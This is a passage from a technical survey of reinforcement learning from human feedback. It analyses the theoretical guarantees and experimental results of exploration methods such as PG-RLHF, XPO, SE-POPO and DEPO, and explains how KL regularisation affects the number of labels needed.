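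The bonus depends on which features the policies have visited, not on how uncertain the fitted reward is, so PG-RLHF does not search for the most informative question. It also has people label every pair it draws in the third step, whereas the interface by Wang and colleagues queries them only if the candidate rewards disagree. Each reward model learns only from the M answers of its own phase, so keeping the labels from earlier phases might save more queries. This would be natural in practice, but the proof would then have to deal with policies that depend on the same labels.

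### Theorem 4.2

The main guarantee, Theorem 4.2 of Du and colleagues, bounds how far the value of the returned policy falls short of the best achievable value. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is with high probability at most

H√(|A| ε_bias) + H³/√T + H³√(βN)/B^(1/4) + H²√(βNd)/(√γ c^(1/4) M^(1/4)) + Hd/(βN).

Here |A| is the number of actions, γ is the curvature constant of the Bradley-Terry model for the range of total rewards, and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the baseline policy. The five terms come from function approximation, the policy gradient, policy evaluation, reward estimation and the bonus. Du and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer neural networks.

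The algorithm estimates values with a linear critic, but the true values may not be linear. The transfer error, ε_bias, is the squared error that the best linear fit on the cover's data makes in the states that the best policy visits. It is zero in linear MDPs and in environments with a separate feature for every state-action pair. In other environments, it may stay above zero no matter how much data the algorithm collects.

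This measure excludes errors in states that the best policy never visits. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the advantage with state aggregation, which treats similar states as one. Suppose H = 10 and the grouped states differ by 0.1 in one thousandth of the states that the best policy visits, and not at all in the rest. A standard guarantee multiplies the largest difference by H², which gives 10, the highest possible value. The guarantee for PC-PG multiplies the average difference along the best policy's path by 2H³, which gives 0.2.

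The second term reflects the limited number of updates. The proof tracks the KL divergence from the best policy to the current one in known states. Whenever the best policy has an estimated advantage of g, one update with step size η reduces the divergence by at least ηg − η²W², where W is the largest possible advantage and is of order H². The divergence starts at no more than log|A|, since the first policy chooses uniformly, and it cannot fall below zero. Over T updates, the advantages therefore sum to at most log|A|/η + ηW²T. With the best step size, the average advantage is at most of order W√(log|A|/T). Halving this term requires four times as many updates but no additional labels.

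In the policy evaluation step, B steps of fitting give the critic an average squared error of order 1/√B over the cover. The policy update needs a bound on the error in each known state, which the threshold β provides. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error for any action in a known state is at most about √(βN × the average squared error). For example, if βN = 100 and the average squared error is 0.0001, the error is at most about 0.1. The square root of the average squared error falls as B^(−1/4).

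**Reward estimation.** The algorithm fits the critic to totals that shift when the fitted reward is wrong. With M comparisons, the error in the reward weights is of order 1/√M. Du and colleagues show that the squared distance between the critics for the true and the fitted reward is at most proportional to the resulting error in the totals. The bound on the distance therefore falls only as M^(−1/4), so halving this term takes 16 times as many comparisons.

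The fourth root seems to come from the proof rather than the problem. The critic is a least-squares fit over a convex set of functions, so it changes by no more than its targets do. Using this fact, the proof should give a rate of M^(−1/2), and halving the term would then take only four times as many comparisons.

The last term is the reward the algorithm loses by pursuing bonuses that are not real reward. It shrinks as the number of phases grows, because less behaviour remains unfamiliar.

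Doubling the product βN halves the bonus term but increases the reward term, and M has to be four times as large to offset that increase. Exploring more thoroughly therefore requires more labels in each phase, because the reward has to be accurate over a wider range of behaviour.

### How often can behaviour be new?

The last two terms depend on a limit on how often an algorithm can encounter something unfamiliar. This limit comes from the elliptical potential lemma, which Du and colleagues take from work on linear bandits by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári.

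Let x₁, x₂, …, x_N be vectors with d entries, and let ζ be a number at least as large as the squared length of any of them. Define the novelty of the j-th vector as

v_j = x_jᵀ (ζI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_{j−1}x_{j−1}ᵀ)⁻¹ x_j.

The lemma states that

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N ≤ 2d log(1 + N/d).

With a single feature that always equals 1 and ζ = 1, the novelties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows like the logarithm of N. With d features, a vector can be novel again if it points in a new direction, but only d directions can be linearly independent.

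The proof uses the determinant of the matrix in brackets. Adding the j-th vector multiplies the determinant by 1 + v_j. The determinant starts at ζ^d, and after N vectors it is at most (ζ + Nζ/d)^d, which it reaches when the vectors spread evenly over all directions. The product of the factors 1 + v_j is therefore at most (1 + N/d)^d. Because v_j is at most 1, it is no larger than 2 log(1 + v_j), and taking logarithms of the product gives the lemma.

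For d = 10 and N = 10,000, the novelties add up to at most 138. Their average is therefore below 0.014, and at most 1,380 of the 10,000 vectors can have a novelty of 0.1 or more.

In PC-PG, the vectors are the features of single steps. PC-PG gives a bonus only to behaviour whose novelty is at least β, so the shares of time that the N policies spend on such behaviour add up to at most (2d/β) log(1 + N/d). With two features and β = 0.2, the average share is at most 12% over 1,000 phases and 0.2% over 100,000 phases. Over ten phases, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Multiplying the average share by H gives the bonus term of Theorem 4.2.

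The factor d can be larger than necessary. If all policies visit features that lie close to a few directions, the determinant grows much more slowly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore state their result in terms of the logarithm of the determinant, which they call the information gain. Their guarantee holds even for infinitely many features, as long as the information gain stays small.

### Measuring novelty on whole trajectories

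In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program observes a reward at every step, and the lemma applies to the features of single steps. In RLHF, people compare two whole trajectories, and if the reward is linear, their answers depend only on the difference between the trajectories' summed features.

Suppose a building has two rooms, A and B, and the two features count the visits to each. In each of 100 comparisons, the first trajectory visits each room once and the baseline trajectory visits neither. We can then use people's answers to estimate the sum of the two rooms' rewards, but not how that sum is divided between them, because rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce the same answers as 0.9 and 0.1.

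With these 100 comparisons and ζ = 4, another trajectory that visits each room once has a novelty of 2/204, or about 0.01. A trajectory that visits room A twice has a novelty of 0.51, because it depends on how the reward is divided between the rooms, which nobody has tested. A single visit to either room has a novelty of 0.13, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot reduce it below 0.125.

The error bound for a trajectory uses the square root of novelty. This is 0.10 for the whole trajectory, but the square roots for the two single visits add up to 0.71. A proof that added up uncertainty step by step would therefore give a large error bound even where the labels determine the total well, and more labels would hardly reduce it.

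Du and colleagues avoid this by keeping the sum together. Write φ(τ) for the summed features of a trajectory τ, θ* and θ̂ for the true and fitted reward weights, and Σ for the regularised covariance matrix of the feature differences in the labelled pairs. The error that the fitted reward causes in the estimated value of a policy is at most the average, over the policy's trajectories, of

‖φ(τ)‖_{Σ⁻¹} × ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ.

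The second factor is the covariance-weighted error from Zhu and colleagues' bound. Apart from a regularisation term, it is of order √(d/M)/γ. The first factor is large if the trajectory points in a direction that the comparisons have not tested. The elliptical potential lemma applies to terms of this form, here with one vector per trajectory instead of one per step.

The lemma is necessary because the algorithm trains each new policy before people have seen any of its trajectories, so the fitted reward may be badly wrong on them. The lemma limits how often this can happen over all N phases, because each novel trajectory becomes part of the distribution from which later comparisons are drawn. It can still happen in any particular phase, including the last, so the theorem applies to a mixture of the policies from all phases rather than to the latest policy alone.

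### Where the baseline policy enters

One mismatch remains. The matrix Σ contains differences between the features of a policy's trajectory τ and those of a baseline trajectory τ₀, while the value of the policy depends on φ(τ) alone. The proof bridges the gap by adding and subtracting the baseline's features:

φ(τ) = [φ(τ) − φ(τ₀)] + φ(τ₀).

The squared norm of the sum is at most twice the sum of the two parts' squared norms, so the parts can be treated separately. The bracket is a difference of the same kind as those in Σ, and the elliptical potential lemma applies to it directly.

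The second part needs an assumption. The labels must also contain information about the directions in which the baseline's own features lie, although people only ever see the baseline in comparison with something else. Du and colleagues assume that, for every policy and every starting point, the average of

[φ(τ) − φ(τ₀)][φ(τ) − φ(τ₀)]ᵀ

is at least c times the average of φ(τ₀)φ(τ₀)ᵀ in every direction. It is a demanding condition, because it has to hold for all policies at once. It fails, for instance, if every trajectory of some policy and every baseline trajectory include exactly three visits to a charging station. The visits then cancel in each comparison, and the answers contain no information about their reward.

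When the assumption holds, the same directions receive more data in every phase because the baseline never changes. After j phases, the average novelty of a baseline trajectory is at most d/(cj). Adding this up over N phases gives roughly (d/c) log N, which grows as slowly as the limit for the first part. The constant c^(1/4) in the reward term of Theorem 4.2 comes from this step.

If the algorithm compared two exploring policies with each other, the distributions on both sides of the comparison would change. With a fixed baseline, only one side changes, which makes the labelled data's coverage easier to control in the proof. The fixed baseline helps the proof more than the labelling, because an improving policy will usually beat a weak baseline by a wide margin, which makes the comparisons less informative.

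### How many labels the theorem requires

Du and colleagues also give settings for all the parameters that bring the shortfall down to ε when ε_bias is zero. Multiplying their values of N and M gives a number of comparisons of order

H²² d⁷ / (ε¹² γ² c²).

Halving ε thus multiplies the number of labels by 4,096, compared with four in Zhan and colleagues' bound. Part of the difference comes from regularisation terms that appear only in the full version of Theorem 4.2, in the paper's appendix. These terms do not shrink when people provide more labels per phase. To make them small enough, β is set proportional to ε⁵, and the number of phases then has to grow as 1/ε⁶.

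The curvature constant γ causes a more serious difficulty. The proof calculates it for the longest trajectory likely to occur in the run, and trajectories have no maximum length. With H = 10, about one trajectory in 200 lasts more than 50 steps, and at a total reward difference of 50 the curvature is about 2 × 10⁻²². Collecting more comparisons makes even longer trajectories likely, so 1/γ grows at least as fast as M^(2H), which outweighs the factor M^(1/4) that should reduce the reward error. As stated, the theorem's bound on that error therefore grows with the number of labels. Cutting off all trajectories at a fixed length would probably repair the argument, because γ would no longer depend on M, although it would still be extremely small for long trajectories.

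The algorithm may perform much better than this bound. In simulations of an environment with 22 states, PG-RLHF did about as well as PC-PG did with the true reward.

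## What goes wrong without exploration, and how do algorithms add it?

PG-RLHF explores by reaching unfamiliar states. A language model that gives its whole response in one step has no such states to reach, so it explores by producing responses it would otherwise rarely produce. Most training runs leave this to chance. The model samples responses as usual, and people or another model compare them. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration.

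### A good response that nobody compares

Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the current policy produces the best one with probability 0.0001. Each comparison shows two responses, so the best one appears about once in 5,000 comparisons. After 5,000 comparisons, there is still a 37% chance that it has not appeared. Even if it appears once, that comparison is weak evidence, because under the Bradley-Terry model people would prefer the worse response 27% of the time.

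The reward model scores the response anyway, using what it learned from other responses. If the long responses in the data happened to ramble, it may have learned to give long responses low scores, even excellent ones.

The policy trains on that score. With a KL weight of 0.05, an accurate score would raise the response's probability from 0.0001 to more than 0.9999. A score 0.2 below those of the other responses would instead divide the original probability by 55. The response would then appear about once in 270,000 pairs, leaving too little data to correct the score.

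Xie and colleagues prove that this can go on for a long time. Their example has two responses, and the algorithm is online DPO, which retrains the policy on all the comparisons after each round. With a probability that does not depend on λ, every policy it produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8λ)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the best value. That is 6 rounds at λ = 0.05, 259 at 0.02 and about 134,000 at 0.01, so the result matters only for small KL weights. A smaller weight makes rarer responses worth finding. Always giving a response with starting probability p incurs a KL penalty of λ log(1/p), and at λ = 0.05 a gain of 1 offsets this penalty even if p is only two in a billion.

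### What offline comparisons can guarantee

A coverage coefficient measures how badly the data under-represent a policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, take the largest value of

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts x and responses y, when the compared responses come from the reference policy π_ref. In the example, a policy that always gives the best response has a coefficient of 10,000. If a number C_glo limits the coefficient of every policy, the data have global coverage. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

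Song and colleagues show that the policy's shortfall is at most of order C√ε, where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The factor C is needed because an error of 1 on a response with probability 0.0001 under the reference policy adds only 0.0001 to ε.

DPO needs global coverage for this guarantee. Suppose there are three responses and the data contain only two. If DPO underestimates the rewards of those two by 0.01 and λ = 0.1, it gives each of them only 90.5% of its proper probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third, unjudged response. If the reference policy never produces that response, the KL penalty is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its penalty would be large but finite.

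Local coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate, bounded reward model, because the policy samples new responses during training and the KL penalty applies to them. Song and colleagues call this method online, but nobody labels the new responses, so by the usual definition it is offline RLHF. The local condition is also weaker protection than it sounds. If the learned rewards lie between −1 and 1, their bound allows the policy a KL divergence of up to 2/λ from the reference, which is 40 at λ = 0.05. A policy that always gives the rare response in the example has a divergence of only 9.2, which is within this limit, so the local coefficient is still at least 10,000.

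Unlabelled samples help with the leak. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, is DPO with an added KL penalty on freshly sampled responses, and it needs no additional labels. On Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

These coefficients can be too pessimistic because they are defined over individual responses, ignoring what the responses have in common. With a linear reward, comparisons between mediocre responses may be enough to rank an unseen excellent one correctly. Song and colleagues describe a linear example in which DPO can raise the probability of the best response even though the data doesn't include it. Exploration matters most when the best response has features that the labelled responses lack.

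### Coverability

The coverage coefficient depends on the data that happen to exist. Coverability measures how well the best possible data could cover all the candidate policies:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π and y of π(y | x) / μ(y | x),

where μ can be any distribution of responses. If there are only two candidate policies, and each always gives its own response, a μ that splits its probability evenly between the two responses gives C_cov = 2. This holds even if the reference policy produces one of them only once in 10,000 attempts. An algorithm that explores can hope to pay for the 2 instead of the 10,000.

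Coverability is small only if the candidate policies have a lot in common. If every possible policy is a candidate, C_cov equals the number of possible responses, which is about 6 × 10¹¹² for 24-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000. A guarantee in terms of C_cov therefore assumes that the network's structure rules out nearly all of these policies.

### Optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is the standard principle for exploration. The algorithm considers every reward function consistent with the data and acts as if the most favourable one were correct. The policy earns a high reward if that function is correct; otherwise, the new data contradict it and the algorithm soon corrects its mistake.

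Pessimism protected Zhu and colleagues' policy from rewards fitted to a single comparison, but it also makes a policy avoid the rare response in the example because nobody has compared it. That is sensible when no more labels are coming, but a poor way to decide what to label next.

An optimistic algorithm can compute an upper limit on each response's reward when the list of responses is short. With language models, it would have to search all plausible reward functions and all responses at once, which is difficult. Xie and colleagues avoid this search by using the reward function that a policy already contains.

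### The reward function inside a policy

For a single prompt, the usual objective is to maximise the average of r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's responses. Define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The KL divergence is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy and λ log Z is its value, which we can call V. Solving for the reward gives

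r(y) = λ log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + V.

Any policy can thus stand for a reward function, up to the constant V. The constant cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and minimises the sum, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(λ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − λ log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))),

where people preferred y⁺ to y⁻. For example, if λ = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of y⁺ and halved that of y⁻, the implied reward difference is 0.14, and the predicted preference for y⁺ is 53.5%.

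### XPO: one more term

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) works in rounds. In round t, the current policy produces one response and the reference policy produces another, ỹ_t. Someone compares them. The algorithm then chooses the policy that minimises

DPO loss + α · [log π(ỹ₁) + … + log π(ỹ_t)],

where α sets the strength of the exploration. The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to give, and because probabilities add up to 1, other responses become more likely.

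It also implements optimism. The equation for r(y) gives V = r(ỹ) − λ log(π(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)), so for a given reward of ỹ, a lower log π(ỹ) means a higher V. If two policies fit the labels equally well, the term favours the one whose implied reward function predicts more improvement over the reference responses.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.9999 and response B with probability 0.0001, nobody has compared B with anything, and λ = 0.05. The data are equally consistent with B being better than A by 1 and worse by 1. If B is better, the best policy almost always gives B, and log π(A) is −10.8. If B is worse, log π(A) is about 0. The extra term therefore selects the policy that gives B, and in the next round someone compares B with A. If B is in fact worse, each such comparison adds an average of 0.46 to the DPO loss of the mistaken policy relative to the correct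 one. The extra term favours the mistaken policy by 10.8α per round, so the labels outweigh it only if α is below about 0.04.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a bonus related to XPO's has no effect on the policy. It favours reward models under which the best achievable value is high, without measuring that value relative to any particular responses. Adding the same constant to all rewards therefore raises the bonus without changing any predicted preference or the trained policy. XPO's bonus avoids this problem because it depends on the policy's probabilities.

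### What the theorem for XPO guarantees

Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best policy from T rounds falls short of the best regularised value by at most the order of

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

Here R_max is the range of rewards, V_max limits the size of λ log(π/π_ref), |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of comparisons grows with C_cov and with 1/ε² for a shortfall of ε. It does not grow exponentially in 1/λ, which is the improvement over online DPO.

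The guarantee has several conditions:

- People follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The candidate policies include the best regularised policy.
- An action always has the same consequence in a given state, as when a language model appends a token to its text.
- The algorithm finds the exact minimum of its objective in every round. The objective is not convex, so ordinary training may miss the minimum.

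Like basic DPO, XPO trains only on labelled pairs, so its exploration can reduce the total number of labels but not the number per sampled response.

Xie and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three iterations, using labels from another model. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses that corrects for length, while DPO without the extra term scored 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 24.9. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

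### SE-POPO and the range of rewards

The factor e^(2R_max) is a serious weakness because the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with its square, which is 55 at R_max = 1 and 485 million at R_max = 5. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the factor to the lopsided comparisons that arise when one response always comes from a weak policy.

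Suppose the reference response has a reward of 8 points less than the current policy's response and 10 less than the best response. The current response beats the reference 99.97% of the time and the best response beats it 99.995% of the time, so labels from these comparisons barely distinguish the two. Against an opponent with the same reward as the current response, the current response wins 50% of the time and the best one 88%.

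Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent in stages:

1. It starts with the reference policy as the sampler, which supplies the second response in each pair.
2. It trains a policy for T rounds with a subroutine called POPO. POPO adds a bonus to DPO for the average probability with which the new policy is predicted to beat the sampler.
3. The resulting policy becomes the sampler for the next stage.
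4. After about R_max stages, the algorithm returns the last policy.

A weak sampler is enough for steady progress. If the best response almost always beats the sampler, a policy that nearly matches this win rate must be clearly better than the sampler. A policy whose responses beat the sampler 90% of the time is ahead by about 2.2 in reward. After enough stages, the sampler is good enough that the remaining differences in reward show up in win rates. Chen and colleagues prove that when a response's reward is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's response, it falls short of the best reward by at most 20R_max times the difference between its win rate against the sampler and the best response's.

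The resulting theorem gives an ε-optimal policy from a number of samples of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. At R_max = 5, the seventh power is 78,125, compared with 485 million for the exponential factor in XPO's bound. The theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general models. It also needs a KL weight that shrinks faster than 1/√T, which is already 0.01 at 10,000 rounds, and a best policy that isn't too far from the reference.

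Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on a similar Llama 3 model, again for three iterations and with a model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 40.1%, against 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. When the model that had supplied the training labels also judged the results on the same prompts, the win rates over the starting model were much closer, at 92.4% for SE-POPO, 91.8% for XPO and 91.3% for DPO. Chen and colleagues report no error bars. SE-POPO and XPO also produced slightly longer responses than DPO, which Chen and colleagues attribute to exploration bonuses that lower the probability of the sampler's responses.

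They trained a simpler version than the one in the main theorem. The full bonus requires new responses from the policy during every update, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the sampler's responses. They prove a similar guarantee for this version. A separate test with plain DPO supports the argument about opponents. After three iterations, the win rate was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy.

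### When optimism compares the wrong responses

Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this for VPO, an optimistic algorithm that samples this way. In its example, one response is worth 1, two others are worth 0, and the reference policy gives all three equally often. VPO can overestimate the two poor responses relative to the good one. It then samples the poor responses and has people compare them with each other, which provides no evidence about the good one. With at least 16% probability, the policy's value stays at least 1/2 below the best possible for ½ · exp(R_max/λ) rounds.

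Li and Yan also prove a lower bound for methods that, like XPO, sample one response from a fixed reference policy. Two good responses can both beat a poor reference response so reliably that the labels don't show which is better. Some exponential dependence therefore comes from the method itself, not only from the proof.

Their remedy resembles SE-POPO's. It compares responses from two successive policies and measures optimism against the more recent one. The regret bound grows as T^((λ+1)/(λ+2)), which is close to √T for small λ. It grows polynomially in all the other parameters. However, the proof covers only a fixed list of responses without prompts, and the bound grows with at least the square of the list's length, so it offers no useful guarantee for free text.

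### Random draws instead of optimism

Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, uses randomness to explore more deliberately than passive exploration does. It keeps a probability distribution over reward functions that represents how plausible each one is given the labels so far. It draws one function at random from this distribution, acts as if that function were true, and updates the distribution with the new label.

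Suppose the estimated reward of response A is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that of B is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An optimistic algorithm that adds two standard deviations scores A at 0.8 and B at 1.4, so it always tries B. If the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, Thompson sampling tries B about 35% of the time, which is the probability that B is better. As labels narrow the distribution, Thompson sampling tries B less often unless B is better.

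Thompson sampling's random draws are convenient when many people label at once, because separate draws lead to different responses, while an optimistic rule would choose the same one until the next update. However, Thompson sampling needs a whole distribution over rewards, while an optimistic rule needs only an upper limit on each reward. For a neural network, that distribution has to be approximated, for example by a set of reward models trained so that their predictions differ where data are scarce. If all the models wrongly assign a response a low reward, no draw will lead the policy to try it.

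In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use a network that represents uncertainty about the reward and choose responses for the information they provide, which is a different rule from Thompson sampling. With Gemma language models, their online method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The two methods also differ in other ways, including online updates and a small positive amount added to each training signal, so exploration may account for only part of the reduction in labels. The paper's estimate of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

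### A bonus based on the labelled pairs

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that existing exploration bonuses are unreliable when labels are scarce. These bonuses are often averages over the current policy's responses, and a small set of past comparisons gives a poor estimate of them. The policy may then abandon a promising kind of response after a few unlucky labels, though the paper does not test this mechanism directly. The simplified SE-POPO that Chen and colleagues trained had already dropped the average over the policy's own new responses.

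Their method, DEPO, measures uncertainty from the pairs that already have labels. A frozen copy of the language model turns each response into a list of 512 features. Let ψ be the difference between the features of two responses, and let M be the sum of ψψᵀ over all labelled pairs, plus a small regularising matrix. The bonus for a new pair is

b = g · √(ψᵀ M⁻¹ ψ),

where g is a scale factor. This is the square root of the unfamiliarity measure in PC-PG, applied to labelled pairs instead of visited states. DEPO adds b to the predicted reward difference inside the logistic function of POPO's bonus, so that a policy scores better if it produces responses in directions that the labels have not covered.

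Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss in win rate, summed over T rounds, whose exploration term is of order e^(O(S)) · d√T. S limits the size of the reward weights, so the bound still depends exponentially on the reward scale. If every direction has an average squared feature difference of at least m, a second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/m) plus a term that doesn't grow with T. This replacement is never smaller than d√T, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement for diverse data. They assume that ψ has a length of at most 1, so the average squared differences in the d directions add up to at most 1, and m cannot exceed 1/d.

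These are the results after three iterations, in per cent. For the first two columns, the judge is the same preference model that supplied the training labels.

| Method | Win rate, training-type prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
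| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The chat results have error margins of about 0.4 to 0.7 points, so DEPO's lead over POPO is small there. The gain on easy and medium programming problems is larger. The labels in that test came from running the programs, and the paper gives no error margins for it.

The new bonus probably did not cause these gains. To save time, Zhang and colleagues compute it only for stored pairs, where b does not depend on the policy in training, so the bonus can affect an update only by changing how much weight each pair receives. With their preferred setting, a typical b is 0.02, which changes that weight by at most about 2%. The printed formula for this version also has the opposite sign to Chen and colleagues' simplified bonus, so it would raise the probability of the sampler's responses. The sign may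 be a misprint.

Zhang and colleagues also report that DEPO's comparisons cover more directions, but their figures conflict. They give an effective dimension of 81% of all 512 directions, but they also state that the ten strongest directions hold 59% of the total variation. If so, the effective dimension, as they define it, can be at most 29, which is less than 6% of the 512 directions.

### Responses beyond the model's reach

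A bonus changes how training values a response, but the model still has to produce it. A correct proof with a probability of 10⁻¹² under the model appears about once in a trillion samples, and no one can label it before then. XPO's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the algorithm can find the best policy among all candidates. In practice, training lowers the probability of stored responses, and the network's existing tendencies largely determine which others become more likely. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, exploration led to longer responses, which were easy for the model to produce but not useful.

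A bonus can still help if there is a path of gradual improvements. Labels on slightly unusual responses may shift the policy until it can produce a response that was previously too unlikely to sample. When no such path exists, learning needs more computation. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies algorithms that can use a pretrained model only by sampling from it. It shows that learning from little data doesn't require good coverage by that model, but that poor coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of every such algorithm. Its algorithm, SpannerSampling, achieves the best possible data efficiency and runs efficiently if the pretrained model has sufficient coverage.

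## Can staying close to the starting model replace exploration?

Exploration bonuses help when the best policy depends on responses that the starting model rarely produces. A KL penalty limits how much the best policy can depend on them. If the penalty is strong enough, ordinary samples already include nearly everything the best policy would produce, so a bonus adds little.

### How far the best policy can move

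The KL-regularised objective J(π) is a policy's average reward minus λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). As in the derivation of DPO, its optimum for a single prompt is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/λ):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Suppose the reference policy gives a response with reward 0 90% of the time and one with reward 1 10% of the time. The optimal policy gives the better response 23% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.1.

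If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r(y)/λ) lies between 1 and exp(1/λ). So does Z, which is an average of these numbers. It follows that

exp(−1/λ) ≤ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/λ).

The same limits apply to the optimal policy for every candidate reward function, including the wrong ones. The reference policy therefore covers every policy that could turn out to be best, with a coverage coefficient of at most exp(1/λ).

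The table applies this to a response with reward 1 and reference probability 0.0001, when all other responses have reward 0. The last column gives the loss in J of the best policy that never produces this response.

| λ | exp(1/λ) | Probability under the best policy | Loss from never giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00027 | 0.00027 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.00074 | 0.00037 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
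| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.99998 | 0.54 |

At λ = 1, even the optimal policy would give users a worthless response 99.97% of the time, so an algorithm that never finds the best response is almost optimal by this measure. Finding that response starts to matter when λ falls to about 1/log(10,000), or 0.11, and by then exp(1/λ) is already in the thousands.

A strong penalty also leaves little room for training to improve J. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, J under the reference policy is within 1/(8λ) of its best value. At λ = 1, training can raise J by at most 0.125 from there.

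### Why small reward errors cost so little

Since J(π) equals λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*), a policy's shortfall is exactly λ · KL(π ‖ π*). Suppose the fitted reward differs from the true one by Δ(y). The policy trained on it is π* reweighted by exp(Δ(y)/λ), and for small errors its shortfall is about

Var(Δ) / (2λ),

where the variance is taken over the responses that π* gives. An error that is the same for every response costs nothing. This suits RLHF, because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward.

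If the reference policy gives two equally good responses equally often and λ = 0.5, overestimating the reward of one by 0.1 raises its probability from 50% to 55% and lowers the penalized objective by 0.0025. Overestimating it by 0.01 lowers the objective by 0.000025, so an error one-tenth as large causes a loss one-hundredth as large. Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, so an overestimate of 0.1 can make it choose a response that is worse by almost 0.1.

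With n labels, the typical reward error is of order 1/√n. Reducing the shortfall to ε therefore takes about 1/ε² labels if the shortfall is proportional to the error, and about 1/ε if it is proportional to the squared error.

In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove this faster rate for human comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. For small ε, the number of labels is of order log(N)/(λε), where N measures the number of candidate reward functions. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general. When λ is below 1/4 and ε is below 1/256, every algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of log(N)/(λε) or log(N)/ε² labels, whichever is smaller.

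The two rates are equal at ε = λ, so the KL penalty saves labels only when the target error ε is smaller than the KL weight λ. With λ = 0.05, it saves none at ε = 0.1. Ignoring log(N) and constants, it reduces the number of labels from 10,000 to 2,000 at ε = 0.01, and from a million to 20,000 at ε = 0.001.

### Where the labels have to come from

The squared error has to be small on the responses that matter. Zhao and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most 1/λ times the average of Δ(y)² under some policy between the true optimum and the fitted one. Nobody knows this policy in advance, so the labels must come from a policy that resembles it. Their method collects labels in two batches:

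1. People compare responses from the reference policy, and a program fits a reward model.
2. The reference policy, reweighted by this model, becomes an intermediate policy.
3. People compare responses sampled with the help of the intermediate policy.
4. A program fits the final reward model to both batches, and the final policy is the reference policy reweighted by that model.

The first batch must be large enough to bring the reward error below λ for every response. An error of that size can change a response's probability only by a constant factor, so the intermediate policy is close enough to the optimum for the second batch to measure the errors that matter. For rewards between 0 and B, the first batch needs about e^B D² log(N)/λ² labels and the second needs about e^B log(N)/(λε). D² is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared difference on one response to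 their average squared difference on the reference policy's responses.

Earlier bounds multiplied the total number of labels required by a coverage coefficient. In this bound, coverage affects only the size of the first batch, which does not grow as the target error ε shrinks. The method uses no exploration bonus, and labelling pauses only once for training, which is easier to organise than labelling while the policy changes.

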